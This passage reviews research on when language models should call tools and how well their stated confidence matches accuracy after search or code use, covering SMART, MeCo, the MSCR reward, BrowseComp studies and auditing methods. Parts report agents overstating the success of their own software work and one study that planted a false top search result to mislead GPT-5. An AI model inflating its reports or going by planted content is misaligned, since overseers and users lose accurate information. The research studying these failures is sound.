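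A threshold policy can use the model's stated confidence directly, but it gives fine control only if the confidence figures vary enough. Sun and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B how confident it was, from 0 to 100, that it could solve each task without tools, and tried five thresholds. The model repeated the same figure so often that three of the thresholds gave the same result, 1.03 calls per task and 89.5% accuracy. The next threshold reduced calls to 0.52 per task and accuracy to 82.4%, with no setting available in between.

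### Training the model to choose

In *SMART* (Strategic Model-Aware Reasoning with Tools), Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) trained five open models to make better decisions about when to call a tool. They collected questions that mix easy steps with steps that need a tool, such as simple arithmetic with a harder calculation, or a stable fact with one that changes quickly. GPT-4o divided each question into steps, marked the ones that needed a tool, and wrote a reason for each decision. The five models then learned to imitate the results. The tools ran code, searched the web or asked the user for missing details.

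On average, the trained models made 24% fewer calls and performed 37% better than the best comparison method. Llama-3.1-8B improved by less than 2 percentage points in maths, 11 on questions about changing facts, and 27 at recovering the most important details missing from a user's request. But Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model got about 6 points worse at maths.

Qian and colleagues measure overuse as the share of all questions that a model can answer unaided but uses a tool for anyway. On the school maths problems in GSM8K, training reduced overuse from 66.2% to 37.8% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 30.3% to 15.8% for Mistral-7B. On the harder problems in the MATH collection, Llama's rate barely changed, from 35.6% to 35.2%. The trained models still ran code for calculations as simple as 30 × 40 / 2, with the stated reason of making certain of the result. The researchers also noticed underuse,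 especially in GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

One weakness of the method is that every model learned from the same GPT-4o step labels, regardless of its own abilities. However, labels based on a model's own results may not be enough. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 6,000 examples that showed a direct answer where the model had succeeded without tools and a tool call where it had failed. Accuracy rose slightly, from 89.2% to 90.0%, but tool calls also rose, from 0.94 to 1.00 per task.

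### Letting a classifier decide

If a model's activations indicate that it needs a tool but it doesn't call one, software can use the activations to make the decision instead. In the meta-cognition trigger, or MeCo, the model first answers "Yes" or "No" to whether it needs a tool, and a classifier then scores the activations at that word. Right and wrong answers tend to get different scores, so the software keeps or reverses each answer by comparing its score with a threshold, using separate thresholds for "Yes" and "No".

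*Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a meta-cognition trigger on requests that either did or didn't need a tool. With a short prompt, Llama-3-8B correctly decided whether to call a tool 58.3% of the time on its own, 62.7% with a threshold on the probability of the token "Yes", and 74.0% with the trigger. Conventional training on 4,000 examples raised accuracy to 80.8%, and adding the trigger raised it to 82.3%.

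The trained model got worse at some kinds of request it hadn't seen in training, while the trigger usually helped on them. But Li and colleagues gave each request the same label for every model, so a decision labeled correct might not suit the model that made it. They also didn't check whether the final answers improved.

Cheng and colleagues also used their classifier for need to control tool calls directly. When it indicated a need, the software made the model begin a call, and otherwise it blocked the call. On held-out arithmetic questions, this reduced mismatches between need and action from 41.6% to 9.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 37.8% to 14.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On TruthfulQA, mismatches fell from 30.5% to 19.9% and from 28.7% to 15.9%, respectively. These results, too, measure decisions about calling tools rather than the accuracy of final answers.

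Sun and colleagues did measure accuracy. Their software uses a classifier to choose an opening sentence for the model's reply, such as "I need to use a tool for this question", and lets the model continue from there. The table shows average changes for six models, compared with a prompt that doesn't discourage tool use.

| Method | Change in calls per task | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
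| Prompt: only if necessary | −0.06 | −1.0 |
| Prompt: expensive, use sparingly | −0.46 | −8.4 |
| Only if necessary, with written reasoning first | −0.82 | −15.8 |
| Classifier and opening sentence | −0.48 | −1.7 |

On average, the classifier saved about as many calls as the warning about expense and reduced accuracy by a fifth as much. But Llama-3.1-8B often ignored the opening sentence, and its accuracy dropped by almost 10 points.

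The tasks also made the classifier's work easier than it would normally be. Many of the hard tasks involved invented people or enormous numbers, which are easy to recognize. Its AUROC for predicting whether a tool was needed was 0.89 to 0.96 on these tasks, but classifiers trained for six ordinary sets of factual questions reached only 0.64 to 0.84. On one of those sets, HotpotQA, the method halved the number of searches and accuracy rose from 26.0% to 28.8%. On Natural Questions, the method avoided few searches and accuracy fell from 44.8% to 42.0%.

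Wu and colleagues tried to predict utility as well as need. Their need classifier usually led to better use of a limited number of calls, but their utility classifier added little. A model's activations before a search can't contain what the search will find. All these methods require access to the model's activations, so outside developers can't apply them to models like GPT-5.5.

### Fixed rules

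A fixed rule ignores the model's confidence, which helps when the model is confident but wrong. A model that always answers "two" when asked how many r's are in "strawberry" looks certain by most measures, so a threshold policy would skip the tool call, while a rule that sends every letter count to a program would still make it. Fixed rules also help with facts that have changed since training. A model may confidently name a former prime minister as the current one, and its good record on older questions would not reveal the error, but a rule can require a search for every question about who holds an office.

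The same quantities determine whether a rule is worthwhile for a whole class of questions. In Xu and Ma's test, GPT-4o counted letters correctly 82.4% of the time without written reasoning. If a program raised that to 97%, each call would gain almost 0.15 and incur a penalty of 0.02.

In Wu and colleagues' test, making GPT-OSS-120B search for every question, instead of letting it choose, would add 70 searches per 100 questions and raise the average score by 0.04. Always searching is therefore better if avoiding one search is worth less than about 0.06 of a fully accurate answer. For GPT-5.5, it would add 68 searches per 100 questions and raise the score by about 0.01. That lowers the threshold to roughly 0.015, and even this figure is uncertain because the scores are rounded.

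A rule that makes a model call a tool lowers accuracy when the model uses the tool badly. Wu and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 3B on maths problems with large numbers. It scored 0.14 when they limited it to calling the calculator on 20% of the problems, and 0.02 when it could call freely and did so on 97%. Zhang and colleagues found a similar loss on easier problems in their calculator tests. Before making a rule, a developer therefore needs to measure accuracy with and without the tool, using the model and the kind of question the rule will cover.

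Those measurements can also show which classes of question need more than a fixed rule. The rule can be to never call the tool for classes the model almost always gets right unaided, such as one-digit sums, and to always call it where the model is often wrong and the tool reliably helps. A threshold or a classifier is most useful for classes that mix easy and hard questions, such as general factual queries, provided the developer has tested it on questions of that kind.

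## How sure to be of an answer made with tools

A tool call can change both a model's answer and its stated confidence. If accuracy rises from 60% to 80% while confidence rises from 70% to 95%, the answers improve but the calibration gap grows from 10 percentage points to 15. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, tested whether this happens and whether it depends on the kind of tool.

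### Search and code in one small model

The researchers tested three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with 3 billion parameters. One answered from memory, one had a prompt that let it call a tool, and one had been trained with reinforcement learning to use the tool well. The tool was a search program for factual questions and a Python interpreter for maths problems.

To compare confidence, they averaged each version's stated confidence on the questions that all three versions got wrong. Because all of these answers are wrong, the ideal average is close to zero.

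| Questions | Tool | Accuracy: memory / prompted / trained | Confidence in wrong answers: memory / prompted / trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 15.5% / 34.3% / 43.1% | 0.879 / 0.901 / 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 18.7% / 22.4% / 27.4% | 0.859 / 0.911 / 0.967 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 63.4% / 48.6% / 77.0% | 0.971 / 0.913 / 0.890 |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | Code | 12.2% / 4.4% / 18.2% | 0.968 / 0.915 / 0.868 |
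| AIME 2025 | Code | 15.7% / 5.8% / 19.8% | 0.968 / 0.904 / 0.879 |

Search made the model more accurate but also more confident in its wrong answers. Training with code raised accuracy and lowered the model's confidence in its wrong answers to 0.890, which is still far too high. Prompting the model to use code without this training cut its accuracy on all three sets of maths problems.

These confidence figures cover only questions that every version got wrong, so they don't measure overall calibration. If the model was about as confident in its other answers, its overconfidence on Natural Questions would be about 72 points from memory (0.879 confidence − 0.155 accuracy) and 52 points with trained search. The second estimate is close to the ECE of 0.528 that Xuan and colleagues report for the trained model. Search probably improved overall calibration on Natural Questions, because accuracy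 rose much more than confidence did. On HotpotQA, estimated overconfidence rises slightly, from 67 to 69 points.

On MATH-500, by contrast, prompting for code increased estimated overconfidence from 34 to 43 points, because confidence in wrong answers fell but accuracy fell further. When the model was trained to use code, estimated overconfidence shrank to about 12 points.

### Whether noisy evidence is the cause

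Xuan and colleagues attribute the contrast to each tool's feedback. Faulty code often produces an error message, so the model can detect that something went wrong. A search gives no such signal, because it nearly always returns something. The model may then treat finding a document as support for its answer.

This is plausible, but the experiment can't separate it from other explanations. The search questions were about facts and the code questions about maths, so the two tools were never compared on the same task. Xuan and colleagues also used different training methods for search and for code, and either method could have changed how the model states confidence. It would be cleaner to compare the tools on questions that both can help with, such as calculations from published statistics, and to train the model the same way for each.

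Extra work might also raise confidence, regardless of the tool. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that when models got a question wrong at every level of reasoning effort, more reasoning made them more confident in their wrong answers. From the lowest level to the highest, ECE rose by 7 percentage points for OpenAI's o3-mini and 2 for Claude. But extra work can't explain why confidence fell with code, which also involves extra steps.

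A model can be less overconfident when it searches a noisier source. Xuan and colleagues trained their search models on a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and later tested them on the live web, which they describe as noisier. With Wikipedia, the conventionally trained 3-billion-parameter model answered 34.8% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified correctly and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.61. With the live web, it answered 76.2% correctly, so its average confidence can't have exceeded its accuracy by more than 24 points. Its overconfidence was presumably lower because the live web contained more of the answers.

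### What BrowseComp and its successors found

BrowseComp is a set of questions from 2025 whose answers are hard to find on the web but easy to check. Xuan and colleagues cite BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart as earlier evidence that search agents are worse calibrated than models answering without search.

The Chinese results are weaker evidence than they seem that search makes a model more confident. In *BrowseComp-ZH* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 had a calibration error of 59 points without search, and DeepSeek's chatbot, with search, had an error of 65 points. But accuracy also dropped, from 23.2% to 7.6%. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence must have fallen from about 82% to about 73%, so the larger error came from worse answers. OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches repeatedly, had the lowest calibration error of the 24 systems, at 9 points, and the highest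 accuracy, at 42.9%.

*BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) comes closer to a controlled test of evidence quality. It took 830 of the BrowseComp questions, gave the models a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, and changed only the program that searched it. The program that used embeddings found far more of the relevant documents than the one that matched words.

| Model | Accuracy: word matching → embeddings | Calibration error: word matching → embeddings |
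|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% → 70.1% | 13.5 → 9.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% → 35.4% | 69.0 → 54.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% → 36.1% | 22.0 → 12.8 |
| o3 | 49.3% → 63.5% | 12.6 → 16.8 |

Better search lowered the calibration error for seven of the nine models in the main comparison, apparently because more of their answers were right. GPT-4.1's average confidence appears to have risen by several points, while its accuracy rose by 21 points.

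Even badly calibrated confidence can be useful for ranking answers. *BrowseConf* (Ou, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested two open models, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1, on BrowseComp. Of the answers given at 90% to 94% confidence, at most 53% were right. But accuracy was close to zero below 70% confidence and more than double the average above 95%.

Ou and colleagues used this to decide when to try again. The system started a new search whenever confidence fell below a threshold, up to ten attempts. For gpt-oss-120b, accuracy rose from 33.8% on a single attempt to 52.1%, with an average of 3.8 attempts per question. A majority vote over ten attempts reached 47.5%. They also prompted the models to assume that every question has an answer and never to report failure, which may have caused some of the overconfidence.

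Newer models still have large calibration errors on questions of this type. In *K-BrowseComp*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 questions about Korea and allowed each agent ten searches per question. GPT-5.5 got 45.7% right, with a calibration error of 32 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 30.0% right but had a smaller calibration error of 18 points. Neither model ran without search, so the results can't show whether searching caused the calibration errors.

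The effect of search also varies with the subject. *TimeSeek* (2026) found that search helped agents forecast economic and sports events but often made no difference or did harm in politics and in science and technology. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) asked models to judge how confident experts are in statements about climate and health. Models judged correctly 89.3% of the time with search, compared with 48.7% with reasoning alone. Finding the right evidence helped greatly here too, though the test measured knowledge of the experts' confidence rather than the models' confidence in themselves.

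### Frontier agents with code and files

Coding agents should be fairly well calibrated if running code keeps confidence in check. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three leading models attempt 100 software tasks. A second copy of each model then examined the finished work and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
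|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The second copy could read the files but couldn't run anything, so it lacked the feedback that Xuan and colleagues consider important. The results therefore don't contradict their explanation, but they show that an answer made with code tools can look convincing to a reader that doesn't run the code. In one example, the model estimated a task's chance of success at 45% before seeing any solution and 82% after seeing a plausible one, which failed. Asking the second copy to look for bugs lowered the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude.

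Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested six frontier agents that could search folders and run code. They answered 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each. In one condition the folder held only the relevant documents, and in the other it also held many irrelevant ones. Averages for two of the agents, worked out from the published confidence groups, are:

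| Agent | Relevant documents only: confidence / accuracy | Irrelevant documents added: confidence / accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.5% / 82.9% | 97.7% / 78.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.8% / 89.4% | 88.2% / 80.5% |

Adding irrelevant documents made both agents more overconfident, because their accuracy fell while their confidence stayed the same or fell by less. The test is small, and its automatic grader marked some right answers wrong, so the exact gaps between confidence and accuracy are uncertain. The difference between the two agents is still much larger than the effect of the extra documents, so a user learns more from measuring a particular agent than from knowing which kind of tool it has.

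None of these 2026 tests compared an agent's confidence with and without its tools, so the contrast between search and code has still been found in only one small model.

### A reward that keeps right answers ahead

Xuan and colleagues also tried to remove the overconfidence through training. They started from RLCR, a reward that gives a point for a right answer and subtracts a Brier penalty for inaccurate confidence. Under RLCR, a right answer at 0% confidence earns 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a wrong answer at 0% confidence, which is the highest score a wrong answer can get.

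An honest attempt still earns more on average than a deliberately wrong answer, but the difference is tiny on hard questions. A model with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.01 on average if it states 10% confidence. If it states 30%, it earns −0.03 on average, which is worse than giving any wrong answer at 0% confidence.

The margin-separated calibration reward (MSCR) removes this overlap. With q as the stated confidence, a right answer earns

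1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²),

and a wrong answer earns

−β₂q².

The weights β₁ and β₂ are positive numbers that set how much confidence counts. A right answer always earns at least 1 and a wrong one never earns more than 0. With both weights set to 1, the rewards are:

| Answer and confidence | RLCR | MSCR |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 100% | 1 | 2 |
| Right, 50% | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| Right, 0% | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong, 0% | 0 | 0 |
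| Wrong, 50% | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Wrong, 100% | −1 | −1 |

In the hard-question example, the model now averages 0.11 when it states 10% confidence and 0.07 when it states 30%, both clearly better than giving up.

Equal weights also keep honesty the best policy. In general, a model with a chance p of being right earns most by stating

q = β₁p / (β₁p + β₂(1 − p)),

which equals p only when the weights are equal. If β₂ is twice β₁, a model with a 50% chance does best by stating 33%. With equal weights, MSCR is the same as RLCR with a smaller Brier penalty, apart from the overall scale. Setting both to 1 amounts to halving the penalty.

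Xuan and colleagues separately tested RLCR with a third of the usual penalty, and the results for the 3-billion-parameter search model were indeed similar:

| Reward | Accuracy, Natural Questions | ECE, Natural Questions | Accuracy, SimpleQA Verified | ECE, SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual reward for search training | 43.1% | 0.53 | 34.8% | 0.61 |
| RLCR, full penalty | 22.3% | 0.09 | 21.2% | 0.03 |
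| RLCR, a third of the penalty | 44.5% | 0.31 | 35.8% | 0.20 |
| MSCR | 45.5% | 0.30 | 36.6% | 0.19 |

With the full penalty, accuracy on Natural Questions fell by almost half, and the very low expected calibration error (ECE) came largely from wrong answers given with low confidence. MSCR kept accuracy up and still lowered the ECE from 0.610 to 0.192 on SimpleQA Verified, whose questions the model had not trained on.

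The remaining error is large, and the confidence figures may be cruder than they look. On Natural Questions, the MSCR model's ECE and Brier score are both 0.303, and the two are nearly equal on its other search tests. This happens when a model states only 0% or 100% confidence. The published results would fit a model that states 100% confidence in about half of its Natural Questions answers, of which 65% are right, and 0% in the rest, of which 26% are right. Such figures can flag answers that need checking, but they are not reliable as probabilities.

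MSCR also helped when models used code, lowering the ECE from 0.69 to 0.57 on AIME 2024 and from 0.15 to 0.06 on MATH-500. A model that runs Python can evidently still be badly overconfident on problems that are too hard for it. The study used only models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, so MSCR's effect on frontier agents is unknown.

### Checking an answer by two routes

A system can work out the answer in two ways and compare the results, instead of relying on the model's stated confidence. To count the letters in "strawberry", for example, the model could spell the word and keep a running count, and Python could do the same count separately.

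In this invented example, the model alone is right 80% of the time and the code 95%. Their errors are independent, and when both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer half the time.

- Both are right in 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% of cases.
- They agree on a wrong answer in 0.20 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.5% of cases.
- They therefore agree in 76.5% of cases, and the shared answer is right in 0.76/0.765 = 99.3% of these.

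In general, if the two routes have accuracies a and b, and two wrong answers coincide with probability s, the chance that a shared answer is right is

ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)s).

The value of s matters little here. Even if two wrong answers always coincided, agreement would mean a 98.7% chance of being right.

When the routes disagree, the code is right 81% of the time, the model is right 17% of the time, and neither is right 2% of the time. The code's answer is still the better choice, but it is less reliable than the code's overall 95%. Comparing the routes doesn't raise that 95% if the system always uses the code's answer, but it does separate a large group of answers that are almost always right from a smaller group that needs another check.

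The calculation depends heavily on the errors being independent. The model may misread the question and pass its misreading to the code, in which case both routes give the same wrong answer. The table keeps the accuracies at 80% and 95% and changes only how many of the code's errors come from a shared misreading.

| Questions on which both routes share a misreading | Chance that a shared answer is right |
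|---|---|
| None | 99.3% |
| 3% | 96.1% |
| 5% (all of the code's errors) | 94.1% |

At 3%, an answer that passes the comparison is barely more likely to be right than the code's answer alone. At 5%, it is slightly less likely to be right, because all of the code's errors pass the comparison while some of its right answers don't.

In the letter-counting example, this happens if the model misspells the word as "strawbery" before either count begins, so both routes return two. To avoid this, the software can copy the word directly from the user's question into the program, while the model spells the word itself for its own count.

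Two searches can share an error if they find the same false page. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built collections of articles about invented people and events, then placed one false article at the top of the first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, even though true articles were still available and it could search without limit. It rarely searched further when sources conflicted, and it stayed highly confident. A second agent that started with the same top result could easily repeat the error. Two websites that copied the same press release would not be independent sources either.

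Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, three models predicted whether each software task would succeed before the work began. All three agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right, because most of the tasks failed and the models all overestimated the chance of success. When they looked for bugs in the finished work, all three agreed on only 44% of the tasks, and 38% of those shared predictions were right.

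Sánchez also found that the six frontier agents tended to miss the same questions. The average correlation between two agents' results was 0.43 with the original grading and 0.21 with a provisional regrading (0 means no linear relation). Both figures are too high to treat agreement between these agents as independent confirmation. The best way to learn how much to trust a shared answer is to count how often shared answers have been right on similar questions.

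### Auditing the whole system

A developer has to test a combined system as a whole, because errors also arise between the model and its tools, and separate scores for each don't capture those errors. The test needs questions with known answers that weren't used to train the system, write its prompts or choose its thresholds. The questions should resemble those real users will ask, and the system should run exactly as it will in use.

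For each question, the developer should log:

- the model's answer and confidence before any tool call
- which tool it called, with the exact input and output
- the final answer and confidence
- whether the final answer is right
- for a search, the passage that supports the answer

Asking the model for an answer and a confidence figure before it calls a tool can change whether it calls one, so the developer should get both from a separate run of the same questions with the tools switched off. Comparing the two runs then shows whether the tools improved the answers, raised the model's confidence, or did both.

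Calibration needs to be measured separately for each tool, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose a system states 85% confidence on all of 200 questions. It uses code for 100 of them and gets 95 right, and uses search for the other 100 and gets 75 right. It is 10 points underconfident with code and 10 points overconfident with search, but the combined results hide both errors because it is right 85% of the time overall. Answers made without a tool and answers where a tool call failed each need to be measured separately too.

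If confidence is consistently too high for one tool, the developer can correct it by fitting a curve that converts stated confidence into the observed rate of success. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, this reduced GPT-5.2-Codex's ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. But the curve doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence, and the model's AUROC was only 0.58, so its confidence was still a poor guide to which answers were wrong. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise concludes that agents' stated confidence can help rank their results but needs correction before anyone reads it as a probability. The developer should fit the curve on one set of questions and test it on another.

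In *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) also warn against relying on calibration alone. One method they tested, based on the token probabilities of a substitute model, appeared well calibrated but was barely better than chance at separating successes from failures. They therefore report the ECE, the Brier score and the AUROC, along with a score for the decisions a user would make by accepting or rejecting answers at different thresholds.

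Their own method can also help locate a weak step. A language model takes the claim that an agent completed its task, breaks it into smaller claims, attaches evidence from the agent's record, and estimates its confidence in each. The software then multiplies the estimates. For a letter count, the claims might be that the program received the right word (98%), that it treated capitals as the user intended (97%), and that the model reported the result correctly (99%). The product is about 94%, and the treatment of capitals is the first thing to check because it has the lowest estimate. Multiplying assumes that the claims are independent once the record is known, which may not hold if one misreading affects several of them.

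The grading also needs an audit, because a confident correct answer marked wrong looks like overconfidence. Sánchez's grader rejected some correct answers for their wording, such as "$8.4M" where the key had "$8.4 million". Under the original grading, agents had stated more than 80% confidence in 72% of the answers marked wrong. A provisional regrading lowered that share to about 50%.

An audit of a small group of answers leaves a wide margin of error. If 95 out of 100 are right, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%. A developer would need about 300 answers in a row without an error to support a claim that fewer than 1% are wrong. Testing a claim like the 99.3% in the two-route example therefore takes several hundred answers on which the two routes agree, for each kind of question and each tool. The developer also has to repeat the audit when the model, its tools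 or the documents it searches change, because the old results describe a different system.
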